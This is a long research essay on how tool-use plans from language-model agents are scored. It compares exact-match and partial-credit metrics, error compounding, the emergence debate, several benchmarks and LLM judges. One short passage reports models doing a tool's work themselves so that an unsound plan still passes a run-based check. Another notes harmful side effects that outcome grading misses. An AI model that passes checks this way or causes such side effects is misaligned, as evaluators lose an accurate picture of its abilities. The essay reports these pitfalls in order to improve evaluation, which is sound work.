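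They don't count how often each pattern occurs, but their scores give some idea of when models choose the wrong tools. Each task with independent calls has a direct request and an indirect one that only hints at what the user wants. Claude-4 names exactly the right tools for 84.6% of direct requests and 44.5% of indirect ones. Its parameter score falls much less, from 83.9% to 79.4%, so vague requests seem to harm the choice of tools more than their use. The comparison is not quite fair, though, because the parameter score probably leaves out the tools Claude-4 missed. With indirect requests, it finds only 66.8% of the required tools on average, which is less than its parameter score.

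### Wrong links hide among the parameter errors

Dependency errors of both kinds make up only about 0.8% of the failures in DisasterBench, but this figure doesn't measure how often models get the links between steps wrong. The program checks the inputs, which repeat every link, before the dependency fields, so it almost always counts a wrong link as a parameter error. It records a dependency error only for a plan like D, whose dependency fields contradict its inputs. The 0.8% therefore shows that models rarely produce such contradictions when the rest of the plan is correct up to that point. To find out how often links are wrong, Chen and colleagues would need to divide the parameter errors into wrong references and wrong values from the request.

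You and colleagues come closer to measuring this. For plans with the right tools, they check whether each required argument comes from the right place, which is either the user's request or a particular earlier tool. Then

source error rate = arguments with the wrong source / required arguments.

One of plan B's three inputs has the wrong source, so its rate is 1/3. Plan C uses the wrong file, but the file name comes from the request, as it should, so its rate is 0. The measure therefore separates two plans that the first-point-of-failure procedure groups together. However, a reference in their format names only the earlier tool, so the measure misses plans that take the wrong output from the right tool.

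A Llama-3.1-8B model trained with the full method had a source error rate of 5.54% on everyday tasks with tools it had not seen in training. A version whose training reward required every argument to match exactly had a rate of 10.15%. These rates are per argument, so the share of plans affected is larger. If errors were independent, a plan with three arguments would have at least one wrong source 16% of the time at the lower rate and 27% at the higher one.

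These two versions have almost the same average tool-F1, at 98.06 and 97.64, but 69.30% of the first version's plans are correct, compared with 57.96% of the second's. Better sources explain only part of the difference, because the full method also gives partial credit for values copied from the request. Both are small models trained for this kind of task, so their error rates are weak evidence about the best current models.

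As of 2025, larger models also had trouble keeping track of values. *Towards Reliable Benchmarking* (Maekawa, Hassell and colleagues, 2025) tested models on tasks built from made-up functions, where a call with a wrong input returns a random number instead of an error message. Strong models often made valid calls but passed on wrong or outdated values. Restating the earlier values at every step raised GPT-5's success rate from 62.5% to 81.3%. The reminder added no new information, so many of the failures probably came from losing track of values rather than misunderstanding the functions.

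### Why the error count doesn't match the gap

In 35.8% of failed plans, the first error is a parameter binding error, but only about 15% of failed plans have every tool right and in order. The figures differ because a plan whose first error is a parameter can also have a wrong tool later.

With direct prompting, for example, GPT-5.4 produces 107 failed plans. The first error is a wrong tool in 59 of them, a parameter error in 31 and extra steps at the end in 17. Only 14 of the 140 plans with the right tools fail. All 14 must be among the 31, because they can't have a wrong tool or a wrong length, and no failure is labelled a dependency error. The other 17 of the 31 also have a wrong tool, a wrong length or a wrong step number.

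The size of this overlap varies a lot between models.

| Model and method | Plans with a parameter error first | Plans with the right tools that still fail |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, tree-of-thought | 26 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4, direct prompting | 31 | 14 |
| DeepSeek-R1, RAP | 104 | 8 |
| Ministral-8B, RAP | 140 | 14 |

When Gemini makes a parameter error, its tools are usually right, whereas Ministral-8B's almost never are, at least by the benchmark's count. Across all models and methods, about 1,260 of the 3,050 plans whose first error is in parameter binding have the right tools throughout. With RAP, only about 260 of 960 do. Chen and colleagues explain RAP's results by suggesting that the search finds a plausible first tool and then has trouble with parameters, but this explanation is weakened by the fact that most of these RAP plans have something else wrong too.

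The smaller number is more useful to someone trying to improve a model, because correcting only the inputs, outputs and links in GPT-5.4's plans would make 14 of them correct, not 31. No tool runs while the model is planning in this benchmark, so choosing the wrong file at step 0 doesn't force the model to choose the wrong tool at step 1. Some of the other 17 plans probably contain two unrelated mistakes, although Chen and colleagues describe the first error as the root cause and later ones as its consequences.

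### The case of DeepSeek-V3.2

DeepSeek-V3.2 matched the reference plan exactly 57.94% of the time when it wrote its plans directly. When Chen and colleagues asked it to reason in writing first, exact match fell to 36.05%, and the share of failures that began with a parameter error rose from 32.7% to 76.5%. They call this "instruction clash" and argue that writing free-form reasoning interferes with writing a plan in a strict format. To test this, they kept the same prompt but turned on the setting that forces valid JSON, and exact match rose to 62.23%, slightly above the direct-prompting result.

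The details of the fall don't look like an ordinary problem with parameters.

| Out of 233 plans | Direct prompting | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 135 | 84 |
| Tool accuracy | 159 | 96 |
| Right tools but another mistake | 24 | 12 |
| Parameter error first | 32 | 114 |
| Tool mismatch first | 55 | 30 |

Tool accuracy fell by 63 plans, even though fewer plans had a wrong tool as their first error, and the gap halved. If the model had started to fill in parameters badly, tool accuracy should have stayed about the same and the gap should have grown. At least 102 of the 114 plans whose first error was in a parameter also failed on tool accuracy.

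Misnumbered steps would produce this pattern. The benchmark numbers steps from 0, but a model that has just written "Step 1" in its reasoning might number its plan from 1. The program would then find a difference in the first field and record a parameter error, and tool accuracy would also be 0. References to earlier steps would all shift by one too, so the plan could still be consistent and might run. If numbering were the only fault in 51 of the 102 plans, it would explain the whole fall in exact match.

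This is an inference, because Chen and colleagues don't report how many parameter errors were wrong step numbers. The model may have made more mistakes of several kinds. If numbering were the only fault in all 102 plans, correcting it would have given 186 exact matches. The model reached only 145 with the JSON setting, so some of those plans must have had other faults, unless forcing JSON caused new errors.

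That test doesn't settle the question either. Format errors made up 0.0% of the failures when models reasoned first, so the setting can't have helped much by repairing broken JSON. Settings of this kind usually require the whole reply to be JSON, which leaves little room for written reasoning before the plan. The setting may have helped by shortening the reasoning and so removing any numbering the model would have copied from it. Chen and colleagues conclude that the model's reasoning was sound and only the formatting got worse, but the result would be much the same if the model had barely reasoned.

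Checking the step numbers in the saved plans would show how much of the fall came from numbering. A separate label for wrong step numbers would prevent the confusion in future results for both RAP and DeepSeek-V3.2.

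## Why longer plans widen the gap

Under exact match, one mistake fails the whole plan, so every extra step is another chance to fail. Partial credit still counts the steps that are right, and a longer plan has more steps that can earn credit. The gap between the two scores therefore tends to widen as plans get longer.

### How small error rates add up

Suppose a plan has T steps, each step is right with probability p, and a mistake at one step makes a mistake at another neither more nor less likely. Then

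expected share of correct steps = (p + p + … + p) / T = p

chance that all T steps are right = p × p × … × p = p^T.

If each step has probability p of being correct, the expected share of correct steps is p for a plan of any length, whether or not mistakes are independent. If they are independent, the probability that all n steps are correct is pⁿ, which shrinks with each added step unless p is 0 or 1.

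Suppose a model picks the right tool at 97% of steps. It gets the parameters right 93% of the time when the tool is right, and the links right 98% of the time when both the tool and parameters are right. All three are then right, as exact match requires, at 0.97 × 0.93 × 0.98 = 88.4% of steps.

| Steps | Share of steps right | Every tool right | Whole plan right | Gap in points | Whole plan right ÷ every tool right |
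|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88.4% | 97.0% | 88.4% | 8.6 | 91% |
| 5 | 88.4% | 85.9% | 54.0% | 31.9 | 63% |
| 10 | 88.4% | 73.7% | 29.2% | 44.6 | 40% |
| 15 | 88.4% | 63.3% | 15.7% | 47.6 | 25% |
| 20 | 88.4% | 54.4% | 8.5% | 45.9 | 16% |

At five steps, 86% of plans have every tool right, but only 54% are entirely correct. At ten steps, with the same accuracy per step, the figures fall to 74% and 29%.

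The gap peaks at about 15 steps and then narrows, because so few plans are still perfect that exact match can't fall much further. A small gap on very long plans therefore doesn't indicate good performance. The last column keeps falling, which is another reason to prefer the conditional rate to the gap in points.

### Shared causes and mixed difficulty

Real mistakes often have a common cause. A model that numbers its steps from 1 instead of 0 gets every step wrong at once. If all mistakes were like this, each plan would be either entirely right or entirely wrong, and 88.4% of plans would be perfect at any length. At the other extreme, no plan would contain two mistakes, so each mistake would ruin a different plan. These extremes give the limits

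1 − T(1 − p) ≤ chance that all T steps are right ≤ p,

where p is the average over the steps, and the lower limit is 0 if the left side is negative. With p at 88.4%, between 42% and 88% of five-step plans are perfect. For ten-step plans, the range is 0% to 88%, so the average share of correct steps says very little about how many long plans will work.

Differences in difficulty between requests also affect how quickly the share of perfect plans falls as plans get longer. Suppose a model gets 99% of steps right on half of all requests and 78% on the other half, an average of 88.5%. If every request were equally hard, 29% of ten-step plans would be perfect. With the mixture, 49% are perfect, because about 90% of the easy plans succeed and 8% of the hard ones do. The share falls quickly at first and then more slowly, since most of the remaining successes are on easy requests.

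Both effects make long plans succeed more often than p^T predicts, where p is the success rate on one-step plans. Success can fall well below p^T only if the steps in longer plans are harder. One mistake causing others isn't enough, because exact match is already 0 after the first mistake and later ones reduce only the partial credit.

### Results by plan length

Chen and colleagues find that exact match in DisasterBench falls sharply with every planning method when the reference plan has more than two steps. Gemini 3.1 Pro is near-perfect on one-step plans but gets about 53% to 61% of four-step plans exactly right, depending on the method.

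There are 35 one-step tasks. If "near-perfect" means 34 of them were correct, or 97%, the simple model predicts 89% for four steps. Linked errors can't explain why the actual score was lower, because with the same error rate per step they can't bring it below about 89%. On average, at least 10% to 12% of the steps in the four-step plans must have been wrong, compared with 3% in the one-step plans. (This ignores plans that fail only because of extra steps at the end, but Gemini wrote at most three of those with any method.) Repeating the one-step error rate accounts for only about 8 of the 36 to 44 points lost, although Chen and colleagues describe the fall as a compounding difficulty.

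The structure of the tasks suggests why the steps get harder. Unlike one-step plans, longer plans have links between steps that the model can get wrong. They may also need a tool that the request doesn't hint at, like the format conversion in the flood plan. Some branch, so a model can lose the point by choosing a different workable order.

DisasterBench can't show what happens in long plans because only three of its 233 tasks need more than four steps (one each with five, six and nine), and Chen and colleagues group them together. Even the four-step result is hard to judge, because the published counts by length add up to only 205 tasks and don't include the number with four steps. The results by length also leave out tool accuracy, so we can't check whether the gap widens.

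Ma and colleagues report how often models choose all the right tools in the right order for plans with one, two and three tools. The table compares these results with what the simple model predicts from each one-tool score.

| Model and planning method | One tool | Two tools | Predicted | Three tools | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, full plan | 78.6% | 80.5% | 61.7% | 67.4% | 48.5% |
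| GPT-4, one step at a time | 84.3% | 70.4% | 71.0% | 57.1% | 59.9% |
| GPT-3.5, full plan | 74.3% | 73.0% | 55.2% | 54.8% | 41.0% |
| GPT-3.5, one step at a time | 67.1% | 28.9% | 45.1% | 11.8% | 30.3% |

When GPT-4 writes full plans, it scores slightly higher on two-tool tasks than on one-tool tasks. This is probably chance, as there are only 70 one-tool tasks and two more correct answers on them would have reversed the order. When GPT-4 gets feedback from running the tools, it scores higher with one tool (81.4%) than with two (78.6%).

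GPT-4's full plans also beat the prediction by a wide margin, but the prediction is uncertain. With 70 tasks, the true one-tool rate could plausibly be as high as 88%, which would raise the prediction for three tools to 68%, almost exactly what GPT-4 achieved. A longer request may also give more clues about which tools it needs.

GPT-3.5's score falls much faster than predicted when the model plans one step at a time. Ma and colleagues found that models planning this way tend to stop after feedback that a step has succeeded, even if the request isn't finished. Stopping early can't hurt a plan that needs only one tool, so the one-tool score doesn't reflect this weakness.

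A model that tends to write plans of a certain length can also score better on tasks that need that length. When Llama-2-13B writes full plans, it gets 7.1% right on tasks that need one tool, 18.9% on those that need two and 10.7% on those that need three. Ma and colleagues suggest that small models may not fully understand the request and tend to write two-tool plans regardless.

These scores cover tools alone, so they don't show the gap either. ComplexTool-Plan comes closer, since the gap was much wider on its hard tasks, but those tasks differ from the easy ones in more than length.

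### Does strict scoring make progress look sudden?

The formula p^T also matters when comparing models over time. Suppose five successive models get 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% and 99% of steps right. Their shares of perfect ten-step plans are 0.6%, 2.8%, 10.7%, 34.9% and 90.4%. Step accuracy improves steadily, but judged by exact match, the first two models seem unable to plan and the last seems to have mastered it. On a test of 100 plans, the first model would more likely than not get no plan completely right.

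This effect is the basis of a dispute about how language models improve. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that many of these sudden gains come from the choice of score. If an answer has L tokens (short pieces of text, such as digits) that must all be right, and each is right with probability p, the chance of success is roughly p^L, which can rise sharply while p rises smoothly. The expected number of wrong tokens is roughly L(1 − p), which falls smoothly as p rises.

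To test this, Schaeffer and his co-authors had models from the GPT-3 family multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones, then scored the same answers in two ways. When every digit had to be right, the ability to get longer answers right seemed to appear suddenly as models grew. When the score counted the edits needed to correct an answer, the improvement was gradual. Accuracy also fell with answer length roughly as p^L predicts, although that formula assumes independent errors, which the researchers say is false. With more test questions, even the smallest models did better than chance.

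"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" reports that more than 92% of the emergent abilities others had claimed on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests, appeared under just two scores, exact string match and a multiple-choice score that gives no credit for a near miss. The paper also produces a sudden jump in measured ability on purpose, by giving image classifiers credit only when they label every image in a group correctly.

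Jason Wei, the lead author of the 2022 paper, has replied that for tasks like arithmetic, only the right answer matters, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* (2024). His reply is strong for plans, because an official who needs a flood map can't use nine-tenths of a plan. When step accuracy rises from 80% to 90%, the share of usable ten-step plans more than triples. That increase is real for the people who rely on the plans, but it doesn't show that anything changed abruptly inside the model, or that the change was unpredictable. Schaeffer and his co-authors accept that the best score may depend on what people want.

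In the same article, the computer scientist Tianshi Li objects that the paper doesn't explain how to predict which scores will jump, or when, so the abilities remain unpredictable. That objection is weaker for exact match on plans, because a researcher can track step accuracy long before plan scores jump and use it to estimate when they will. If errors are independent, a model will get half of its ten-step plans right when its step accuracy reaches 93.3%. The estimate will be wrong to the extent that errors share causes or later steps are harder.

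Some jumps remain even with continuous scores. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) replaced right-or-wrong scoring on two multiple-choice exams with continuous measures, such as the probability a model gave to the correct answer. Performance still began to improve at a particular point in training. A review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), concludes that the choice of score explains some reported jumps but not all. Schaeffer and his co-authors don't dispute this, since they claim only that some of the reported abilities were illusions.

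*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that combining easy and hard tasks can create an apparent threshold, and recommends examining each difficulty level separately. For plans, that means reporting results by length. Otherwise, a model that has learned to handle four-step plans could seem to improve suddenly on a benchmark where most plans are that length.

### Step accuracy over long tasks

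Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use the same formula to ask how long a task can get before a model's success rate falls to some level s. Setting p^H equal to s and solving for the length H gives

H = ln(s) / ln(p).

A model with 90% step accuracy has a 50% chance of completing a plan of about 7 steps. At 99% accuracy that length rises to 69 steps, and at 99.9% to 693. Halving the error rate roughly doubles the length, even when accuracy improves only from 99% to 99.5%, a change that would barely show on a short test. Sinha and colleagues argue that short tests can therefore make progress seem to be slowing when it isn't. Because step errors compound, step scores can understate progress and strict scores can make it look abrupt.

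They also tested whether step accuracy stays constant in practice. They gave models a list of common five-letter words, each with a number from −99 to 99. At every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Since the researchers supplied both the plan and the facts, the model only had to carry out the steps. An update counted as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong. Plan C gets credit for its last two calls on the same principle.

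All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. But even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, it would have taken 69 turns to reach that point. Accuracy per turn fell as the task went on, even though no later step was inherently harder than the first, so the simple model of constant accuracy was too optimistic here too.

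Sinha and colleagues considered two explanations for the drop in accuracy over many turns, the growing length of the conversation and the model's own earlier mistakes. To separate them, they rewrote the conversation so that a chosen share of the earlier answers was wrong. With no errors in the history, accuracy at turn 100 was still lower than at the start, but larger models did better, and the largest were nearly perfect. With more errors in the history, accuracy fell further, even in the largest models. They call this effect self-conditioning and suggest that the models continue the pattern of mistakes they see.

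A long conversation can lead to the first mistake, which lowers exact match. Self-conditioning begins only after a mistake, so it lowers partial credit on a task that has already failed exact match. It would therefore narrow the gap between the two scores even as the model's work gets worse.

Versions of Qwen3 trained to reason at length before answering didn't show self-conditioning, even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because their reasoning didn't refer back to those answers. For models that don't reason first, removing the earlier turns from the conversation helped, but telling them to check their own answers didn't fully solve the problem.

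In another test, Sinha and colleagues gave models many words at once and searched for the longest list each model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. The last column gives the constant step accuracy that would produce each result.

| Model | Longest list | Implied step accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 99.99% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 99.95% |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 99.94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 99.81% |

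At these rates, GPT-5 would succeed on 99.9% of ten-step tasks and Gemini on 98.2%, a difference that a test of a few hundred tasks could easily miss. Yet GPT-5 can handle a list 18 times as long as Gemini can. Without written reasoning, none of the models tested could handle more than six words, including the very large DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2.

These models date from 2025, and adding numbers is much simpler than writing a tool-use plan. The models didn't have to choose tools, and there was only one right answer. Sinha and colleagues say that doing well on their task is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks. They also note that their measure of success on a whole task gives no credit for correcting a mistake. An agent that sees an error message and repairs the call can still finish the job, so p^T may underestimate success on tasks where mistakes are easy to undo.

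## Correct plans that differ from the reference

Exact match gives a 0 to many plans that work. Such a plan might run independent steps in a different order from the reference, use another tool with the same effect, word an image prompt differently or, like plan D, leave out a redundant field.

Even a simple chain can have several correct versions. In NESTFUL's four-call poster problem, the reference plan divides the area of the square by 2 and then by pi before taking the square root. Dividing by pi and then by 2 gives the same radius. An incorrect plan might keep the original order but divide the whole area by pi in the third call, instead of half of it.

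| Plan | Tool-F1 | Matching calls | Exact match | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Divides by pi, then by 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 | Yes |
| Divides the whole area by pi | 1 | 0.75 | 0 | No |

The faulty plan gives a radius of 1.92 feet instead of 1.36, yet it has more calls that match the reference than the correct plan does.

### Five scores on one set of plans

Basu and colleagues, most of them at IBM, presented the NESTFUL benchmark at a conference in November 2025. Of its 1,861 tasks, 1,415 are mathematical word problems that use 40 tools and need 5.1 calls on average. The other 446 use more than 880 general programming functions and need 2.1 calls on average. Every tool has working code, so Basu and colleagues could run each predicted plan as well as compare it with the reference.

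The first four scores are an F1 for functions (the tools), an F1 for parameters, the share of calls that match (partial match) and the share of plans that match completely (full match). The fifth, win rate, is the share of tasks in which the plan runs and produces the reference answer. The prompt included one or three worked examples.

| Model and number of examples | Function F1 | Parameter F1 | Partial match | Full match | Win rate |
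|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, three | 0.74 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o, one | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| DeepSeek-V3, three | 0.69 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| DeepSeek-V3, one | 0.69 | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.09 | 0.43 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, three | 0.63 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| xLAM-8x22b, three | 0.50 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.06 |

With three examples, GPT-4o's function F1 is 14 points above its success rate, and its full match score is 32 points below it. Function F1 also does a poor job of separating good models from bad ones. Llama-3.1-8B's function F1 is only 6 points below DeepSeek-V3's, but DeepSeek-V3 solves more than five times as many tasks.

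Full match exaggerates some differences. With one example, GPT-4o's full-match score is three times DeepSeek-V3's, but its win rate is only 1.4 times as high. Adding two more examples triples DeepSeek-V3's full-match score and raises its win rate by 17 points, but doesn't change its function F1.

GPT-4o's plans match the reference completely in 28% of cases, and the average share of matching calls across all plans is 38%, so in the remaining plans only about 14% of calls match on average. Yet at least 44% of those plans give the right answer. Basu and colleagues explain that models can reach the right answer with calls that differ from the reference.

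The labels on calls, such as `var_1`, may also make a correct plan differ from the reference plan. If a model numbered its calls from 1 and the reference plan started at 0, every argument that refers to an earlier call would differ, though the model's plan would run correctly. Basu and colleagues describe the match as covering tool names and arguments, which include these references to earlier calls but not the labels themselves.

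That could also explain why full match is higher than win rate in the last two rows of the table. A plan that matches the reference completely should always win, because running the reference plan gives the right answer. But if a model wrote the right references and forgot to label its calls, its plan would match and then fail to run. At least 11% of xLAM-8x22b's plans matched without winning, though missing labels may not be the cause.

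### Deeper nesting and lost variables

The top four models solve about 75% of tasks in which only one call depends on another. Their win rates drop sharply when a task has two or more such dependencies. They also do worse when one call needs the results of two others. For example, to find the difference between the squares of 4 and 3, a model has to call the squaring tool twice and keep track of which result is which.

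These are win rates, so strict matching can't explain the drop. But part of it may come from the type of task. The programming tasks are much shorter than the mathematical ones, so they probably make up most of the single-link tasks.

Basu and colleagues found in the models' outputs that the models had trouble assigning labels, using the output names given in the tool descriptions, and passing the right label and output to later calls. As far as they know, none of the open models had seen this notation in training. They also ran some models in a loop, one call at a time, which needs no labels. Mixtral-8x22B's win rate rose from 0.07 to 0.30, but DeepSeek-V3's rose only from 0.43 to 0.46, and the win rate of a small model, Hammer2.0-7b, fell from 0.16 to 0.07. The notation was therefore probably a serious obstacle for Mixtral but not for every model.

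The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the win rates are a poor guide to what models can do in late 2026. The disagreement between the scores is more likely to persist, because it comes from how the scores work.

### More reference plans, or tasks with only one

The simplest remedy is to accept several reference plans. This works when the alternatives are few and someone can list them. Ma and colleagues did this for substitute tools, which raised GPT-4's score by less than two points. But the number of alternatives can grow quickly. A plan with five independent lookups has 120 possible orders, and if either of two tools works for each lookup, there are 3,840 correct plans. Comparing plans as graphs instead of lists avoids having to list every order, but someone still has to identify the substitute tools.

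Another option is to write tasks that have only one right plan. Chen and colleagues claim a one-to-one alignment between requests and plans in DisasterBench, and their expert reviews and detailed tool descriptions make this more plausible. But the claim can't be strictly true for the 32 tasks with branching plans, because each has at least two workable orders. A good test would be to have several experts write plans from the requests alone and see how often they agree.

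Even if the claim held, this approach would limit what a benchmark can cover. Many ordinary requests can be handled in several ways, and a benchmark that leaves them out can't measure how well a model chooses among good options.

### Comparing the final state

A grader can compare the final state instead of the sequence of calls. Suppose a customer asks an airline's agent to change a seat and add a bag. The grader makes two copies of the booking database, applies the reference plan to one and the agent's calls to the other, and compares the results. The order of the two changes and the number of times the agent looks up the booking don't affect the score.

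In τ²-bench, the agent talks to a simulated user, and both can act on the same system. Each task comes with a valid sequence of actions, but according to Sun and colleagues, the score depends on the outcome. The Berkeley leaderboard is somewhat stricter because it checks at the end of each turn, so an agent that makes a correct change one turn early would fail even if the final state were right.

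The main drawback of a state check is that designers must build a simulated system that behaves like the real one. They must also decide which differences matter, since two good runs might leave different timestamps or log entries. A state check also can't grade requests for information. The flood request changes nothing in any database, so an agent that did nothing would pass unless the grader also checked the answer.

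### Running a reference agent at the same time

Checking an answer is difficult when the right answer keeps changing. One task in the *LiveMCP-101* benchmark (Yin, Shen and colleagues, 2025) is to list the five most recently opened unresolved issues in a busy software project. A stored answer could be out of date within hours.

Yin and colleagues store a plan instead of an answer. At test time, a reference agent follows the plan exactly, while the agent being tested works on the same request and may use different tools or steps. A language model then compares the two results and gives a score from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counts as success.

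The 101 tasks draw on 260 tools and need an average of 5.4 calls, with a maximum of 15. In one of the hardest, a parent has to work out a child's favourite basketball team from a clue about a Spielberg film, then find places to stay near the team's arena 60 days from now for $150 to $160 a night. GPT-5 completed 59 tasks, the most of the 18 models tested, including 26 of the 30 easy ones but only 16 of the 41 hard ones.

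This method also catches mistakes that comparing plans cannot, such as when a tool returns the right data and the agent misreads it. Yin and colleagues call these output parsing errors and found them across the models they examined, though wrong parameter values were more common.

The plans take a lot of work to produce. A language model drafted them, and experts then spent about 120 hours correcting them, or more than an hour per task. Each plan also had to pass at least three trial runs. Even so, the agent being tested and the reference agent may not search at the same time. An agent may take up to 30 rounds to finish, and someone could open an issue or book a room between its search and the reference agent's.

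### Language models as judges

Yin and colleagues give their judge a fairly easy job, because it mainly has to recognise the same facts in a different format. On a sample of 30 tasks, Cohen's kappa between its scores for results and those of human experts was above 0.85 for each of six models (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). Kappa for the steps was lower, but still above 0.78.

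Tasks with no single right answer are harder to grade. *MCP-BENCH* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) gives agents vague requests that need tools from live services. A program checks that the tools exist, the inputs fit the tools' schemas and the calls run. A language model then scores the planning and the result. Wang and colleagues shuffle the prompt and average several scores to make the model's scoring more stable. Yin and colleagues object that such grading is subjective because there is no fixed right answer, but requiring one would exclude many of the open-ended requests that people make.

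*AgentJudgeBench* tests the judges themselves. It has 3,808 synthetic workflows, each with a reference plan and an easy, medium and hard version of the request. The hard versions are vaguer, but the plan stays the same. Five models write plans, and six others or the same ones judge them, once with the reference and once without. For each plan, the judge gives 0, 0.5 or 1 for the choice of tools, the parameters, the order, and how much of the request the plan covers. A program scores the same four things by comparing the plan with the reference. Then

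alignment = 1 − average difference between the judge's scores and the program's.

Alignment falls as requests get vaguer, and it falls about 1.5 times as fast when the judge has no reference. On hard requests without a reference, all six judges have similar scores (77% to 82% in the paper). Larger judges do hardly any better than smaller ones. Combining all six doesn't help either, which suggests that they make the same mistakes.

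These percentages are less impressive than they look, because the default score in the prompt without a reference is full marks. A judge that gave every plan full marks would have an alignment equal to the plans' average score. The results fit this pattern quite well. Average alignment on hard requests varies only from 78% to 80% between judges, but from 71% to 84% depending on which model wrote the plans. When the default was half marks, alignment rose by 5.6 points for the weakest planner but by no more than 1 point for the three strongest, so lenient judging is probably only part of the explanation.

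A more basic problem is that the program penalises good plans that differ from the reference. It scores the order by comparing tools position by position. In the hazy-photo task, the plan that detects objects before counting people would score 1/3 for order and 1 for everything else. A judge that correctly gave this plan full marks would have an alignment of only 83%.

People checked the program's scores on 120 hard requests, with one person per request. They agreed with it 92.7% of the time overall but only 82.5% on parameters, because the program marks down extra arguments that the tool would accept. Of the 21 disagreements about tools, 9 involved an equivalent tool or a defensible extra call. The ranking of judges also changes when they are compared with the human verdicts instead of the program's, with QwQ-32B falling from first to fourth.

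### Does a reference help the judge?

Giving the judges the reference plan lowered alignment by 3.9 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1.5 points for GPT-5.4. *AgentJudgeBench* attributes this to anchoring, where the judges stick too closely to the reference's order and mark down equally good plans with a different order.

In a follow-up test, judges received the reference plan for a different task. Gemini's alignment on hard requests was 78.9% with the wrong reference, 78.9% with the right one and 84.6% with none. Having any reference, whatever it contained, may have made Gemini stricter. This seems more likely than the paper's explanation, anchoring, because if Gemini had compared each plan with a reference for an unrelated task, it would have failed nearly all of them and its alignment would have dropped sharply.

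Sun and colleagues got the opposite result with a later model, which they compared against human verdicts. Gemini 3 Pro agreed with those verdicts on 92.2% of 720 plans when it had a reference and on 80.8% when it didn't. It probably helped that they told the model to check whether a plan would solve the task, not whether it resembled the reference, and not to treat a different route as an error in itself.

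Of 267 plans that people judged correct by hand, 54, or one in five, took a different route from the reference. Exact match would have rejected all 54. The judge rejected 4 of them (7%), and 4 of the 213 that followed the reference (2%).

Judges can also be too generous. Jia, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *What is Your Agent's GPA?*, cite earlier work showing that fixed rules underestimate agents' success, while language models overestimate it because they miss details in long records. They use separate judges, none given a reference, for the plan, the choice of tools, the calls and so on. Together the judges found 95% of the 281 errors that people had marked in a set of agent runs, compared with at most 55% for a single judge. The 95% figure doesn't show how many correct steps the judges wrongly flagged, and their scores agreed with people's only 73% of the time on average.

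### When running a plan gives the wrong verdict

A bad plan can pass when it is scored by running it, although this seems like the fairest test. For example, the model may supply the answer from memory. Basu and colleagues found that the best models in their loop sometimes did a tool's work themselves and still got the right answer. That might be fine for a person who wants the answer, but it doesn't show that the model can use the tools, and it won't work for facts the model can't have memorized, such as today's rainfall. Maekawa and colleagues avoided this problem by using made-up functions.

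A plan can also reach the right answer by luck. Suppose the official had asked only whether the water would be more than a metre deep. If both storms cause that much flooding, plan C gives the right answer from the wrong file. Running it again with the same files wouldn't reveal the mistake, but running it with radar data from a dry Monday and a wet Tuesday would.

Repeating a task does help when an agent behaves differently each time. τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, has a score called pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts. An agent with a 60% chance of success on each independent attempt has a 13% chance of succeeding four times in a row.

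Harmful side effects are harder to detect. Jia and colleagues note that a result can look correct even if the agent did something unsafe to get it. If plan E had sent every driver a road-closure notice, the flood depths would still be right, and checking the flood database would not reveal the problem. The grader also has to record emails and other outside actions, or define minefields, as ToolSandbox does.

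A good plan can still fail if a live service is down or changes its format, and the failure is counted against the agent. Sun and colleagues suggest using plan scores to separate these failures from those caused by bad plans, since a high plan score with a low success rate points to a problem in carrying out the plan.

Sometimes a correct plan differs from the reference because the reference is wrong. One task by Yin and colleagues is about the first five YouTube results for "AI-generated art tools", but their published reference plan searches for "AI art generator tutorial". If they used that plan in the test, an agent that followed the request would probably report different videos and fail. In NESTFUL, Basu and colleagues could check the mathematical plans against answers that people had already validated. But for the 446 programming tasks, they produced the reference answers by running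 the reference plans. If one of those plans didn't match the request, its answer would be wrong too, and running it again wouldn't reveal the mistake.

### Do better plans succeed more often?

If plan scores are useful, higher-scoring plans should work better when agents carry them out. Sun and colleagues tested this with three models on 200 tasks from ToolSandbox (the simulated phone) and 200 from τ²-bench. Each model wrote a plan and carried it out. In a second version of the test, Gemini 3 Pro criticised the plan and the model revised it once before starting.

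The table shows the results before and after revision. The execution score is the average credit on ToolSandbox and the average reward on τ²-bench, both out of 100.

| Test | Model | Plans judged correct | Execution score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToolSandbox | GPT-4o | 61.5% → 84.5% | 79.2 → 83.3 |
| ToolSandbox | Qwen3-VL-235B | 75.5% → 88.0% | 79.1 → 84.6 |
| ToolSandbox | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 81.5% → 92.0% | 86.0 → 89.4 |
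| τ²-bench | GPT-4o | 35.0% → 65.5% | 56 → 63 |
| τ²-bench | Qwen3-VL-235B | 32.5% → 62.5% | 58 → 61 |
| τ²-bench | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 43.0% → 83.5% | 62 → 69 |

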